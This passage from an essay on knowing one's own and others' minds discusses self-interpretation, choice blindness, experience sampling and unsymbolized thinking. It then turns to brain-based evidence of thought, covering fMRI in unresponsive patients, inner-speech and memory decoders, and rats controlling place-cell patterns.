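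Defenders of folk psychology reply that it was never meant to explain sleep, and that it is very good at predicting what people will do. Two friends who agree to meet by the fountain at noon will usually both turn up, and no neuroscientist could predict that by examining their brains. Folk psychology may also have changed little since the Greeks because they got a lot right. Whether brain research could show that beliefs don't exist depends on what a belief is. Fodor's theory requires sentences in the head, which could turn out not to exist, but beliefs as dispositionalists or Dennett understand them would survive almost any discovery about the brain.

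Critics have also charged that eliminativism refutes itself. If Churchland is right, neither he nor anyone else has beliefs. But a sincere assertion expresses a belief, they argue, so without beliefs his words would be meaningless and nobody would need to take them seriously.

Churchland answered with a parody. Vitalists held that living things are alive because they contain a vital spirit. In the parody, a vitalist tells a sceptic that if there were no vital spirit, the sceptic would be dead, and dead people can't make meaningful claims. The vitalist has assumed that life requires vital spirit, which is what the sceptic denies. In the same way, Churchland's critics assume that meaning requires belief.

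That is a fair reply to the charge as it stands, but the two cases are not quite alike. Biologists can now say what being alive consists of without mentioning vital spirit, but nobody has yet said what asserting something, or being right or wrong about it, consists of without mentioning states that have content. The philosopher Lynne Rudder Baker pressed this point in *Saving Belief* (1987). Churchland hoped that neuroscience would eventually provide the replacement, and he may be right, but that hope doesn't outweigh the everyday success of explaining people by their beliefs. His argument does take away some certainty, because if a thought has to have a content that can be true or false, then even "there are thoughts" depends on a theory that could be wrong. If it is wrong, something is still going on in the walker's head, but she misdescribes it when she calls it a thought.

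### Interpreting oneself

Even if people have beliefs, they may still have to work out what those beliefs are. The philosopher Peter Carruthers, in *Knowledge of our own thoughts is just as interpretive as knowledge*, argues that people learn about their own attitudes with the same mental faculty they use on everyone else. He calls this faculty mindreading, meaning the ordinary ability to work out what people think. It relies only on sensory evidence, which in one's own case includes inner speech, mental images, behaviour and circumstances. When the walker hears herself say silently "left, by the fountain", she takes the words to express a belief about the exit, much as her friend would if she said them aloud. Carruthers calls his account the Interpretive Sensory-Access theory.

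A review of *The Opacity of Mind* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews calls its author, Carruthers, the heir of Gilbert Ryle, who argued in 1949 that people find out about themselves in much the same way as they find out about others. Ryle also allowed that people can listen to their own "silent soliloquy". The review points out that Carruthers's theory leaves out a large part of the mind. He thinks people know without interpretation that they are seeing a tomato, picturing a face or feeling a want, but must rely on interpretation to know their judgements, decisions, beliefs, intentions and the like. These are most of what philosophers mean by thoughts, and in Ayan's interview *There Is No Such Thing as Conscious Thought*, Carruthers says they never become conscious. Inner speech does, but he considers it evidence of a thought, not the thought itself.

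Most people would say that they know directly what they think. Carruthers's explanation is that mindreading relies on a simplifying rule, that anyone who thinks they are in a certain mental state is in it. This saves a lot of effort in understanding other people. If a man says "I want to help you", his listener already has to decide whether he is sincere or being ironic, and would never finish if she also had to ask whether he had interpreted himself correctly. When people apply the rule to themselves, it excludes the possibility that they are mistaken. They accept their first interpretation of their own inner speech without noticing that they have interpreted it.

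Carruthers's main example of the evidence comes from experiments on cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of acting against one's own views. Students who oppose a rise in tuition fees write an essay in favour of one. Some are led to feel they have no real choice, while others sign a form saying they take part freely. Afterwards, the students who felt free report much weaker opposition, and a few even support the rise, although their essays are no better argued than the others'. If the researchers first ask how important the issue is, these students call it unimportant and then report the same opposition as before.

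Carruthers argues that these students have not changed their minds. They feel bad about having freely done something harmful, and they choose whichever answer makes them feel better. If they had direct access to what they really believed about fees, they would know they were lying, and lying ought to make them feel worse. So they must be learning their "belief" from their own answer.

The argument is ingenious, but the experiment it relies on has not replicated well. David Vaidis and colleagues (2024), in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, repeated an experiment of this kind with 4,898 people in 39 laboratories. People who wrote essays against their own views shifted toward what they had written, compared with people who wrote neutral essays. But those who felt free to refuse shifted no more than those who did not, and Carruthers's explanation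 depends on their shifting more. The shift that remains might be a real change of mind, caused by thinking up arguments.

Other evidence comes from children and from psychiatric conditions. The psychologist Alison Gopnik found that children who have just discovered they were tricked can report their own earlier false belief no earlier in life than they can predict another child's. Carruthers told Ayan that autism goes with difficulty in understanding both oneself and others, and that schizophrenia distorts insight into both. If people had a separate faculty for reading themselves, he would expect some conditions to damage self-understanding but spare understanding of others, or the reverse. The pattern suggests that the two abilities share a good deal, though it does not show that they share everything. Gopnik's task also only partly tests introspection, because the children were reporting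 a past belief.

The philosophers Shaun Nichols, Stephen Stich and Alvin Goldman accept that people sometimes interpret themselves and sometimes make up thoughts they never had, but hold that people can also detect their own thoughts directly. Carruthers objects that no one who holds this kind of two-method theory has explained when people use each method, and that people make these mistakes even about ordinary thoughts, where direct access should work if it ever does. This is a reasonable complaint about an unfinished theory, but experiments designed to produce mistakes can't show how people normally know what they think when they get it right.

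One respondent to Carruthers's essay raised a different difficulty. Suppose a man hears himself say inwardly that fees should not go up. To conclude that he believes this, he needs some reason to think that he usually believes what he says in inner speech. He could hardly have learned that without some other way of checking his beliefs. Carruthers can answer that people don't reason from evidence here. They hear the meaning of their inner speech as they hear the meaning of a friend's remark, and if the process is reliable, it gives them knowledge. But this answer makes his theory less alarming than it first sounds, because the walker can know what she believes about the exit without having to work it out from evidence about herself.

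*Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* describes another route to one's own beliefs that needs no inner speech. When the walker is asked whether she believes that the exit is on the left, she thinks about the maze, not herself. She decides that the exit is on the left and concludes that she believes it is. This inference looks mad, since the location of an exit is no evidence of what anybody believes. Yet it nearly always gives the right answer, because if she reasons from the claim that the exit is on the left, she believes that claim, even if the exit is on the right. Carruthers accepts this kind of account for perception but doubts that it works for beliefs. He thinks her answer about the exit must come either in inner speech, which would need interpreting, or as a silent judgement, which she would need an inner sense to detect. The review replies that people constantly reason from their beliefs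 without first detecting them through an inner sense, and questions why they should need one here.

The review also distinguishes how people know their own minds from how reliably they do. A person might have to interpret herself and still be right about her own mind far more often than about anyone else's, because she has more evidence. Carruthers agrees that people generally know their own minds. On his theory, they have good evidence of their beliefs but cannot be certain of them.

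### Misreported reasons

The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson had already argued that people know much less about why they do things than about what they think. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), they described asking 52 shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. Shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but none mentioned its position when explaining the choice. When the researchers asked whether position could have made a difference, virtually everyone denied it.

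In another experiment, students memorised pairs of words, some of which the researchers had chosen to bring a particular answer to mind. For example, students who had learned "ocean" and "moon" were more likely to name Tide when later asked to name a detergent. Overall, these pairs doubled the rate of the expected answers, from 10% to 20%. The students could remember the words, but they usually gave other reasons for their answers, such as that Tide was the best-known detergent or that they liked the box.

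Nisbett and Nancy Bellows also ran a study in which people read about a job applicant and rated her. Some read that she had spilled coffee during the interview, which greatly affected how flexible they thought she was, though they did not know it. Making the judgements themselves did not help the raters explain them, and their accounts were much the same as those of other people who had only been asked to guess what would influence such ratings. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that both groups were relying on common assumptions about what influences people.

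In *Unconscious Influences on Decision Making*, Ben Newell and David Shanks (2014) suggested another explanation for the stockings result, that shoppers may have looked at the stockings from left to right and tended to favour the last pair they examined. A shopper who said that this pair seemed the best quality might then have been giving her actual reason. Position would have mattered only by affecting which pair she looked at last. So some people whom Nisbett and Wilson counted as wrong may have known what persuaded them without knowing what caused it.

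The work of Petter Johansson and Lars Hall at Lund University in Sweden is harder to explain away. In *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task* (2005), they and their colleagues showed 120 people fifteen pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. On some trials, they then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for a reason. On three of the fifteen trials, the experimenter used a conjuror's trick with a hidden second card to hand over the rejected photograph instead.

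People noticed at once on about 13% of the switched trials. The figure rose to no more than 26% even when the researchers counted everyone who later claimed to have suspected something. The rest explained a choice they had not made, with as much confidence and detail as when they explained a real one. One man said he liked the woman's earrings, which can't have been his reason, because the woman he had picked wasn't wearing any. The researchers named the effect choice blindness.

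Faces seen for a few seconds don't matter much, so people may have trusted the experimenter over their own memory. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (2012), Hall, Johansson and Thomas Strandberg tested opinions on more important subjects. They gave 160 people a survey on moral principles or current political issues. After people had answered, a trick page reversed the meaning of two statements. When the researchers asked people to discuss their answers, 69% accepted at least one reversed statement as what they had said, and many argued for the opposite of their original position. Nisbett and Wilson had allowed that people can know their attitudes, as opposed to their causes, with "near certainty". That now looks too strong for attitudes that people have not thought much about. Some of those surveyed may have had no settled view to report, like Schwitzgebel's in-between cases.

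People can do better with help. Claire Petitmengin and colleagues (2013), in *A Gap in Nisbett and Wilson's Findings?*, repeated the photograph experiment but sometimes had a trained interviewer guide people through a careful description of how they had chosen. With this guidance, people noticed the switch 80% of the time. Adam Morris and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective Access to Value-Based Multi-Attribute Choice Processes*, compared people's accounts of their choices with mathematical models of how they had chosen. The options differed in several respects, as films or flats do, and people often described their own process fairly accurately. These tasks gave people something definite to weigh up, whereas Nisbett and Wilson had picked influences that nobody would think to look for. How far to trust an explanation therefore depends a good deal on the kind of influence involved.

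### Catching thoughts at random moments

In the experiments on choice, people explain something they have already done. The psychologist Russell Hurlburt has spent several decades studying the narrower question of what a person was experiencing at one particular moment. In his method, descriptive experience sampling, a volunteer carries a beeper that goes off at random during an ordinary day, and notes down whatever they were experiencing at the instant each beep began. They collect about six moments in a day. Within 24 hours, an interviewer asks them to describe each moment and tries not to suggest an answer. The volunteer repeats this on several more days, typically five, and gets better at it with practice.

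The method avoids two common sources of error, because volunteers don't have to remember much and don't have to generalise or explain. *Unsymbolized thinking* (Hurlburt and Akhter, 2008) describes a woman, called Evelyn, who was holding a crystal mug when the beeper sounded. When the interviewer asked whether she had been aware of the mug, she said, "I always pay attention to that mug," and explained that she liked how heavy it felt. But when the interviewer asked about the moment of the beep, it turned out that she had been aware only of a thought about the price of internet service. Researchers who use the method largely ignore statements about what people "always" do.

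Christopher Heavey and Russell Hurlburt used Descriptive Experience Sampling in *The Phenomena of Inner Experience* (2008) to sample ten random moments from each of 30 students. They found five common kinds of experience: inner speech, mental images (which they call inner seeing), feelings, attention to a sensory quality such as a colour or an itch, and thoughts without words or images. Each occurred in roughly a quarter of the moments, and more than one could be present at once. The students differed widely from one another.

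The 2008 sampling found much less inner speech than most people expect. Heavey, Moynihan and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Frequency of Inner-Experience Characteristics by Self-Report*, gave 260 students a questionnaire that asked how often they talked to themselves in their inner voice and how much of their inner experience was in words. The students marked their answers on lines running from "never" to "always" and from "none" to "all". On average, they put inner speech at 68.3% of the time, while the same article gives the figure from the 2008 sampling as 28%.

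Those were different students, but *Measuring the Frequency of Inner-Experience Characteristics* (Hurlburt, Heavey and colleagues, 2021) compared the two methods directly in three studies. The questionnaires gave frequencies two to four times as high as the sampling did. Unless the two methods measure different things, at least one must be badly wrong about how often people have these experiences. People filling in a questionnaire may remember the times they talked to themselves and forget the many moments they didn't. They may also answer a question about "how often" by thinking of situations that call for inner speech, such as rehearsing an awkward phone call. *Investigating Pristine Inner Experience* (Hurlburt and Heavey, 2015) accepts that questionnaires can be valid and useful even if they don't describe experience faithfully.

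Sampling has no independent check either. Schwitzgebel debated the method with Hurlburt in a 2007 book, *Describing Inner Experience?*, and was much less willing than Hurlburt to trust even careful reports of a moment just past. An interviewer may influence the answers, and volunteers who improve with practice may partly be learning what answers the interviewer accepts. What people say about their inner voices does have some outside support. Adults who report little inner speech also tend to do worse at judging whether words rhyme, which is easier if one can hear them in one's head. That supports broad differences between people, but not a report of what was in one person's mind when a beeper sounded. Researchers trying to decode inner speech from the brain might eventually be able to test individual reports.

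### Thoughts without words or images

Hurlburt's most disputed finding is unsymbolized thinking, a definite thought that a person experiences without words, images or any other symbols. Hurlburt and Akhter say that it occurs in roughly a quarter of waking moments, and that many people, including professionals who study consciousness, believe it is impossible.

One volunteer, Abigail, is wondering whether her friend Julio will pick her up in his car or his pickup truck. Her thought is specifically about Julio and those two vehicles, but she has no words such as "Julio" or "truck" in mind, and no picture of either vehicle. Another volunteer, Dorothy, is dragging her feet noisily down a hall. Her thought is close to "Pick up your feet, it sounds like an old lady". She is sure that this describes it better than "I should pick up my feet", though she was not saying either to herself.

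The interview with Evelyn shows how such reports come about. She was watching a television advertisement for NetZero, an internet provider, and wondering how much cheaper it was than Cox Cable. During the interview she put the thought in four or five slightly different ways, all with the same meaning, whereas volunteers who report inner speech soon become confident of the exact words. The interviewer gave her several chances to say that the thought had come in words or pictures, and she turned them down. She seemed rather helpless about it, as if she knew that her answer sounded odd. That counts against the suspicion that she was saying what she thought the interviewer wanted to hear.

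This is a problem for Carruthers, who holds that people know their thoughts only by interpreting something sensory, because it is unclear what Abigail was interpreting. He answers that when the beeper sounds, the mindreading faculty quickly interprets the person's situation and behaviour, along with any recent imagery, and attributes a suitable thought. Nobody notices this interpretation, so the thought seems to have been there already, without words. Evelyn was looking at an advertisement for cheap internet service, so she would naturally conclude that she had been wondering about the price.

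Some examples suit this explanation better than others. A volunteer called Benito was watching two men carry a load of bricks, and reported wondering whether they would drop it. Anyone standing beside him might have guessed as much. Evelyn's example fits less well, because the advertisement did not mention Cox Cable and she could have been wondering which service was faster. A volunteer called Charlene reported deciding between two particular sets of data for a statistics lecture, and weighing the realism of one against the time it would take to explain. She could hardly have inferred all that from her surroundings. Carruthers can still say that she inferred it from an earlier image or bit of inner speech, which she had forgotten. This is possible, but the more forgotten evidence he has to assume, the less reason there is to prefer his account to the simpler one, that Charlene knew what she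 was deciding because she was deciding it.

A better test would give observers all the evidence that Carruthers thinks the volunteer had. They might watch a recording of the scene up to the beep, read the volunteer's account of any recent images or inner speech, and guess the thought. If their guesses agreed with the volunteers' reports and were about as specific, self-interpretation would look like the better explanation. If volunteers regularly reported something more specific, such as Cox Cable, Carruthers would have to explain where the extra detail came from.

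Hurlburt and Akhter take no position on what underlies the experience, and they allow that Abigail's mind could be using words without her being aware of them. So unsymbolized thinking does not prove that thought can occur without the kind of inner language Fodor proposed, nor does it refute Carruthers outright. If the reports are right, though, listening for an inner voice is a poor way to find out whether somebody is thinking, because a person may think about something definite without noticing one.

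### That I think, what I think and why I acted

"I am thinking" is the safest thing people say about their own minds, and it meets the standard of certainty if it means only that something is going on that the speaker would call thinking. Adding that a single self is doing it requires Merlo's extra assumption, and adding that it consists of beliefs and judgements requires folk psychology to be roughly true. There is good evidence for both additions, but neither is beyond doubt in the way Descartes wanted.

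A person's report of what she thinks can be good evidence, but it is not certain. It is strongest when the thought is definite, she is asked at once and the question is about that thought alone. The walker who stops at the fork and says she thinks the exit is on the left is probably right about what she thinks, whether she detected the belief, interpreted her inner speech or just thought about the maze. Her report is less reliable if she is asked what she thought last week, or how much of her thinking is in words. It is also less reliable when she has never made up her mind about the matter, as the reversed surveys suggest.

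People's claims about their own thoughts are least reliable when they explain why they acted. The walker may sincerely say that she remembered the fountain when she had just followed somebody else. She has some advantages over an onlooker, since she may know which considerations she weighed. But if she was influenced by something she would never have suspected, her explanation may be no better than a stranger's guess.

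Hyslop and Jackson's argument from analogy has people establish from their own experience that mental states cause behaviour, and then extend the result to others. Nisbett and Wilson's findings make it risky to rely on introspection alone for the first step. A person can, however, test herself as an investigator would. If the walker learns that the fountain has moved and then turns right, her turn is better evidence that her belief had been guiding her than her feeling that it was. Her friend, watching her, has nearly the same evidence.

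## Detecting thought in the brain

The walker's friend has to judge what the walker thinks from what she says and does. A recording of the walker's brain might provide another kind of evidence, and for some people it is the only kind. Farah (2008) argued in *Neuroethics and the Problem of Other Minds* that the problem of other minds becomes a practical one in two cases. The first is people with severe brain damage who wake from a coma and open their eyes but respond to nobody, so their families wonder whether they are still aware. The second is animals, which can't talk and may act quite unlike people in the same situation, as when a frightened animal freezes instead of struggling.

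### Following instructions in a scanner

Patients in a vegetative state are awake for part of the day but show no sign of awareness. In 2006 Adrian Owen and colleagues described a woman with this diagnosis who seemed to follow instructions during functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which detects the changes in blood oxygen that accompany brain activity. At different times the researchers told her to imagine playing tennis, to imagine visiting the rooms of her home, or to relax. The tennis instruction increased activity in parts of her brain that help control movement, and the house instruction increased it in parts that help people find their way. Healthy volunteers showed similar patterns when following the same instructions. Owen and colleagues concluded that the woman had decided to cooperate and was consciously imagining what they asked.

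Nachev and Husain (2007), in *Comment on "Detecting Awareness in the Vegetative State"*, thought that neither conclusion followed. Imagining tennis activates certain areas of the brain, but those areas can also be active in someone who isn't imagining tennis. Hearing words connected with an action can activate them automatically, sometimes without the person's awareness. Nachev and Husain suggested comparing the responses to "imagine playing tennis" and "do not imagine playing tennis", since both mention tennis but only the first is an instruction to imagine it. They also saw no evidence that the woman had decided anything, because Owen and colleagues would have taken a lack of response to mean that she was unaware, rather than that she had chosen not to cooperate.

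A later study answered the objection about decisions for at least one patient. According to the review *Electrophysiological and Neuroimaging Studies*, researchers tested 54 patients and found five who could change their brain activity at will. One of the five also answered simple questions, using one kind of imagery for yes and the other for no. An automatic reaction to the word "tennis" would not produce correct answers, because the patient has to choose the imagery that fits the facts. Imagining tennis on request shows only that a patient understood the request and meant to carry it out, while correct answers are also evidence of beliefs. A man who correctly indicates that he has a brother presumably believes it.

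Bodien, Allanson and colleagues (2024), in *Cognitive Motor Dissociation in Disorders of Consciousness*, studied 353 adults with severe brain injuries at six centres in several countries. Examiners who did not know the brain test results checked at the bedside whether each patient could follow commands. The patients also heard commands such as "imagine opening and closing your hand" during fMRI, electroencephalography (EEG, which records electrical activity from the scalp) or both. The centres had first tried their methods on small groups of healthy volunteers and detected a response in 70% to 100% of them. To make false positives rare, the centres analysed the recordings automatically and set strict thresholds.

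Of the 241 patients who followed no commands at the bedside, 60 (25%) responded in at least one of the brain tests. The share was 20% among patients in a coma or vegetative state and 32% among those who showed some signs of awareness, such as following an object with their eyes. The 25% figure describes all 241 patients, but *Can she hear me?* applies the figure of up to one in four to patients with a vegetative diagnosis.

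Failing to respond in the brain tests is only weak evidence that a patient can't follow commands. Of another 112 patients who followed commands or spoke intelligibly at the bedside, only 43 (38%) responded in the tests. Bodien and colleagues suggest that the tasks demand more memory and sustained attention than a bedside command, and that patients' abilities vary from hour to hour. If a doctor thinks there is a 50% chance that a patient who doesn't respond at the bedside can follow commands, a negative result should lower that estimate only to about 38%, assuming the test misses such patients as often as it missed the 112 and never gives a false positive.

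A positive result is much stronger evidence, though it isn't conclusive. Among patients who had both tests, fMRI and EEG agreed barely more often than chance would predict, scoring 0.02 to 0.04 on a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. The share of silent patients who responded also ranged from 2% to 45% between centres. Bodien and colleagues attribute the poor agreement to fluctuating awareness or to differences in what the two tests measure, but false positives could also explain it. But earlier studies found that patients with hidden responses tended to recover faster and be better off a year later, which would be surprising if most of the responses were noise. So there is good evidence that some unresponsive patients think, but one positive test is weaker evidence that a particular patient does.

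### Whether brain activity is better evidence than behaviour

Farah argued that brain activity and behaviour are different kinds of evidence about minds. She compared behaviour to an indicator light, which someone can disconnect or switch on by other means. A person may say "ouch" when nothing hurts, or be in pain and say nothing. Most philosophers now think that the mind is more closely connected to brain states than to behaviour. Many hold that mental states are brain states, and others that two people could not differ mentally without differing physically. Farah concluded that, on these views, an observer can be as sure that someone is in pain as that their anterior cingulate cortex, a region active when pain distresses people, is active.

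Farah's conclusion follows only if the observer already knows which brain state is the pain and has detected that state itself. An fMRI scanner detects a change in blood oxygen across a region of many neurons, so its signal is also only an indicator. Farah accepted that such signals might sometimes mislead. She also counted functionalism among the views that support her, but functionalists identify a mental state by its causes and effects. They would count activity in this region as pain in Joe only if it had the causes and effects of pain.

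Researchers relied partly on people's reports to learn which brain activity goes with distress. Patients on morphine often say that they still feel pain but that it bothers them less, and morphine acts mainly on this region. Farah acknowledged that she was accepting other people's reports, and said that a sceptic who would not accept them would have to be scanned themselves. In this respect her argument resembles Hyslop's later argument from analogy, in which similar brain states cause similar thoughts. Her argument doesn't resolve doubts about whether anyone else has a mind, but it can help someone who wonders whether a particular silent patient is in pain.

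Thoughts are harder to match with brain activity than pains are, because there are so many different thoughts. Activity in one region might show that someone is in distress, but no single region will be active when a person thinks the exit is on the left and inactive when she thinks it is on the right. To tell thoughts apart by their content, researchers need to compare detailed patterns of brain activity.

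### How a decoder learns silent words

A decoder is a program that takes a recording of brain activity and estimates what the person is seeing, saying or imagining. Kunz, Krasa and colleagues (2025), in *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses*, worked with four people whom motor neurone disease or a stroke had left with little or no intelligible speech. Surgeons had placed arrays of tiny electrodes in each person's motor cortex, the part of the brain that controls movement, as part of a trial of devices to restore communication. The simplest decoder had to distinguish seven short words:

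1. A word appeared on a screen, and at a signal the participant said it silently. The researchers recorded the activity at each electrode and labelled the recording with the word.
2. From many such recordings, a program learned the typical pattern for each word and how much it varied.
3. The researchers divided the recordings into ten parts, trained the program on nine and tested it on the tenth. They repeated this until every part had served as the test.
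4. They compared the score with chance, which for seven words is one in seven, or 14.3%.

One woman, T12, imagined the mouth movements for each word without making them. The decoder identified her word 72.6% of the time, compared with 97.9% when she tried to say the words aloud. The patterns of brain activity for a word were similar whether a participant tried to say it, said it silently, heard it or read it, though they were weaker in silent speech. For another participant, T16, the decoder was more accurate for words she heard (92.1%) than for words she tried to say (80.0%). A word's pattern alone therefore does not show that a person is thinking the word, since she may be hearing it.

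Kunz and colleagues did find a separate difference in activity between trying to say a word and only imagining saying it. When we attribute a thought to someone, we specify an attitude as well as a content, and the recordings helped to distinguish two things a person can do with the same word. This was true even for a man who could move only his eyes, and whose trying and imagining would have looked the same to an observer.

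To decode whole sentences, Kunz and colleagues used a neural network to convert the recording into probabilities for each speech sound, and a statistical model of English to select a likely sequence of words. They trained this system on up to an hour of silent speech and on older recordings of attempted speech, then tested it on sentences outside the training set. The error rate was the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words in the correct sentence. With a vocabulary of 50 words, the error rates for three participants were 14%, 24% and 33%. With 125,000 words, they ranged from 26% to 54% across two participants, in tests of only 15 to 29 sentences each.

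Chance performance is harder to define for sentences than for a set of seven words. Kunz and colleagues estimated it by randomly re-pairing the decoded and correct sentences 10,000 times and scoring the mismatched pairs. The chance error rate can exceed 100% because a decoder can add any number of extra words. They acknowledge that doing better than chance shows that the output is related to the correct sentence, not that it is accurate. The error rates are therefore more informative than the comparison with chance.

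In these tests, participants silently repeated sentences the researchers had given them. If a man repeats "the exit is on the left", a perfect decoder would reveal the words but not whether he believed them. For Carruthers, the words would still be only evidence of a thought. Hurlburt's sampling suggests that many thoughts may not involve words at all.

In a test closer to ordinary thinking, Kunz and colleagues did not ask for inner speech. T12 had to memorise three arrows, such as up, right, up, and then move a joystick in those directions. While she waited to move, decoders could identify which of two directions she was remembering at each position more often than the 50% expected by chance. They could not do so when she had only one arrow to remember or when she copied a drawing made of three lines, so planning a hand movement does not explain the result. The signals also grew stronger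 when the researchers asked her to memorise the arrows in words rather than as a picture. T16 showed a weaker effect, which appeared only once it was time to move.

In another task, T16 and a man called T15 counted the shapes of a particular colour in a grid. The numbers the decoder produced tended to rise as the count went on. The researchers had set the decoder to predict each number without regard to the ones before, so it was not just filling in the usual order. The numbers did not rise when the participants were instead told to say sentences silently.

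The decoder failed on free thought. It produced more words when Kunz and colleagues asked participants to think about a favourite film quotation than when they asked them to clear their minds, but most of the output was gibberish. The researchers chose not to publish it because they could not tell whether it resembled what the participants had been thinking.

Surgeons will not implant electrodes in most people merely to study their thoughts. Recording from outside the skull is safer, but *Zero-Shot Imagined Speech Decoding via Imagined-to-Listened MEG Mapping* (2026) notes that such recordings give far lower accuracy for imagined speech than for heard speech, often in tests where the decoder chooses among only a few words. The paper proposes converting the magnetic signals of imagined speech into those expected for heard speech, then applying a decoder for heard speech. This avoids training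 a decoder directly on scarce recordings of imagined speech, but it depends on a consistent relationship between the two kinds of signal.

### Decoding remembered scenes

A decoder can produce a description without looking for words in a person's brain. Horikawa (2025), in *Mind captioning*, scanned six people with fMRI while they watched short videos. Other people had written 20 captions for each video, and a language model converted the captions into sets of numbers that represented their meaning. Horikawa trained a decoder to predict these numbers from brain activity. For a video not in the training set, another program started with a meaningless placeholder and changed or added words for 100 rounds, keeping the descriptions whose numbers best matched the decoder's prediction.

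About half the time, the decoder's descriptions correctly identified which of 100 videos a person was watching, where chance was 1%. Horikawa then applied the same decoder, without retraining it on memories, while people recalled videos with nothing on the screen. For the best participants, it identified the right video nearly 40% of the time. Horikawa averaged five recordings for each video to get clearer signals.

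Written descriptions told the participants which video to recall, so the decoder might have been detecting the text they had just read. Horikawa checked this by applying the decoder to brain activity from when they were reading the descriptions. Accuracy fell for everyone, to near chance for most. Leaving out the brain areas that process language made only a small difference. The decoder was therefore probably responding to what people remembered of the scene, and not to sentences in their heads. This does not show that their thoughts were unsymbolized in Hurlburt's sense, because they had been asked to picture the scenes.

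Horikawa describes the output as an interpretation rather than a literal readout. The captions mostly describe what is visible, and the language models reflect what usually happens. Horikawa does not know whether the method would work on an unusual scene, such as a man biting a dog. A fluent description may also be more definite than the memory it describes, like the order for beans in Dennett's example.

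This danger is greater when a program produces pictures. *Seeing Without Seeing* (Zhang, Liang and Zhou, 2026), a review of attempts to reconstruct what people were imagining, reports that researchers have obtained convincing pictures even from scrambled brain data, by generating many and selecting the best. A realistic picture may therefore reflect the program's training images more than the person's brain activity. To guard against this, the researchers behind one system asked judges to choose between the reconstruction and a picture the same program had made from random brain patterns. Both pictures looked realistic, so the judges could not choose by realism.

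Decoders also do worse with imagined scenes than with seen ones. Zhang and colleagues compared published results for five systems in which judges matched each reconstruction to the right image. Scores were 5.9 to 26.1 percentage points lower for imagined images than for seen ones. For one system, MindEye2, the score fell from 90.6% to 64.8% for complex scenes and from 75.5% to 50.2% for simple shapes, where guessing would give 50%. The figures come from two separate reports, so the comparison is rough. They suggest that the systems that do best with seen images may not do best with imagined ones, but Zhang and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis still to be tested.

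### Rats that control patterns for distant places

In *Volitional activation of remote place representations with a hippocampal brain-machine interface*, Lai, Tanaka and colleagues (2023) rewarded rats for producing the brain activity that imagining a place might involve, since rats cannot be asked to imagine one. Each rat first moved through a virtual arena to a series of marked goals by running on a large ball. The researchers trained a decoder to estimate the rat's location from recordings of its place cells. They then disconnected the ball, so that running no longer moved the rat through the arena.

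In one task, the rat's view shifted toward whatever place the decoder detected. Three rats reached the goals this way in an average of 15.1 seconds, compared with 6.9 seconds when they could run. In ten trials they did so without moving. In the other task, the rat stayed at the centre of the arena, where it could turn but not travel, and its place cells moved a virtual object. It received a drink for as long as the object touched the goal. The rats guided the object to the goal and held it there, sometimes without moving the treadmill for many seconds. When the goal moved, they directed the object to the new position. One of the three could not see the object. A fourth rat failed at both tasks.

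Lai and colleagues checked two simpler explanations. If a rat had only been raising or lowering its overall brain activity, it would not have mattered which cells fired, but performance was much worse when the researchers swapped the activity of different cells and reran the decoder. If the rat had been producing patterns for places at random, it would have done about as well with goals in other positions, but it did much better with the actual goals. The activity also resembled that recorded when the rat had visited those places.

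The results are good evidence that the rats could deliberately activate patterns for places other than where they were. The sweeps that Johnson and Redish recorded at maze junctions are weaker evidence of this, because they lasted a fraction of a second and might have been automatic. But the goal in the arena was marked and the rats usually turned toward it, so seeing or attending to the marker might have evoked the pattern without any thought about somewhere out of sight. *Closed-loop modulation of remote hippocampal representations with neurofeedback* makes this explanation less likely, because rats in that experiment learned to activate patterns for places the researchers had chosen, with no specific cue, and could change the pattern when the target changed.

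Whether the rats were thinking of those places depends on what else a thought requires. A place is not true or false, so activating the pattern for the far corner is not by itself a belief or an intention. The rat might have intended the object to be in the corner, expected a drink when it got there, or imagined being there itself. An intention fits the behaviour well, because the rat kept the object where it brought a reward and moved it when the goal changed. Someone who follows Dennett could reasonably say that the rat wanted the object at the goal. A representationalist would want evidence that the rat represented the object being there, not just the place.

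The researchers also built the connection between the pattern and the object's movement. They showed that a rat can use such a pattern when a machine responds to it, but not that the same pattern guides a rat choosing a passage in an ordinary maze. Lai and colleagues claim only that the same mechanisms could underlie people's ability to imagine being elsewhere.

### Calibrating decoders on reports and known stimuli

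Every decoder depends on labelled examples. For Kunz and colleagues' silent speech, the label was the word or sentence on the screen, which they assumed the participant was saying. For Horikawa's videos, the labels were captions by people who were not in the scanner. For the rats, the label was the animal's location as it ran. Critics can therefore object that a decoder doesn't verify a thought independently. If people misunderstand their instructions or misdescribe what they are imagining, the errors affect the decoder or the test of its accuracy.

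Zhang and colleagues note that researchers can compare a reconstruction with a picture the person saw, but not with one the person imagined, because nobody can observe it. Imagery experiments therefore use a stand-in, such as a picture the person memorised earlier. The gap between the stand-in and the imagined picture is a systematic bias and not just random noise, so collecting more recordings will not remove it. For example, if a woman asked to recall a painting of a red barn remembers it as brown, a decoder that correctly produced a brown barn would receive a lower score. In every image reconstruction Zhang and colleagues reviewed that had been scored against a picture, the person was recalling a picture seen earlier rather than making one up.

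The objection is right that decoders can't remove all doubt about other minds, but which doubts remain depends on how the decoder was trained. People often misreport why they acted and how much of their thinking is in words, but training a decoder doesn't usually require them to report either. It requires a man to say "up" silently when a screen shows "up", which is much harder to get wrong. The researchers who studied rats didn't need reports, because they knew where the animal was when they trained the decoder. The remaining doubt is whether a pattern that represents a place when the rat is there means the same thing when the rat is somewhere else.

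The best reply is that several imperfect measures can correct one another. The first thermometers had to agree roughly with people's sense of hot and cold, but people later used thermometers to show that this sense was unreliable. A cool bath, for example, feels warm to a hand that has been in ice water. Something similar has begun to happen with mental imagery. People with aphantasia say that they cannot picture things at will. Yet Zhang and colleagues describe an experiment in which a decoder could use activity in the visual cortex to identify what such people were trying to imagine. On that evidence alone, a researcher might have concluded that these people had mental images without knowing it.

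A second test made this less likely. Decoders trained on what people saw also worked when people with ordinary imagery imagined things, but did not work reliably for people with aphantasia. So the brains of people with aphantasia held information about what they were trying to imagine, but not in the form that seeing it would take. This helps explain how their reports could be right, even though the first decoder seemed to contradict them.

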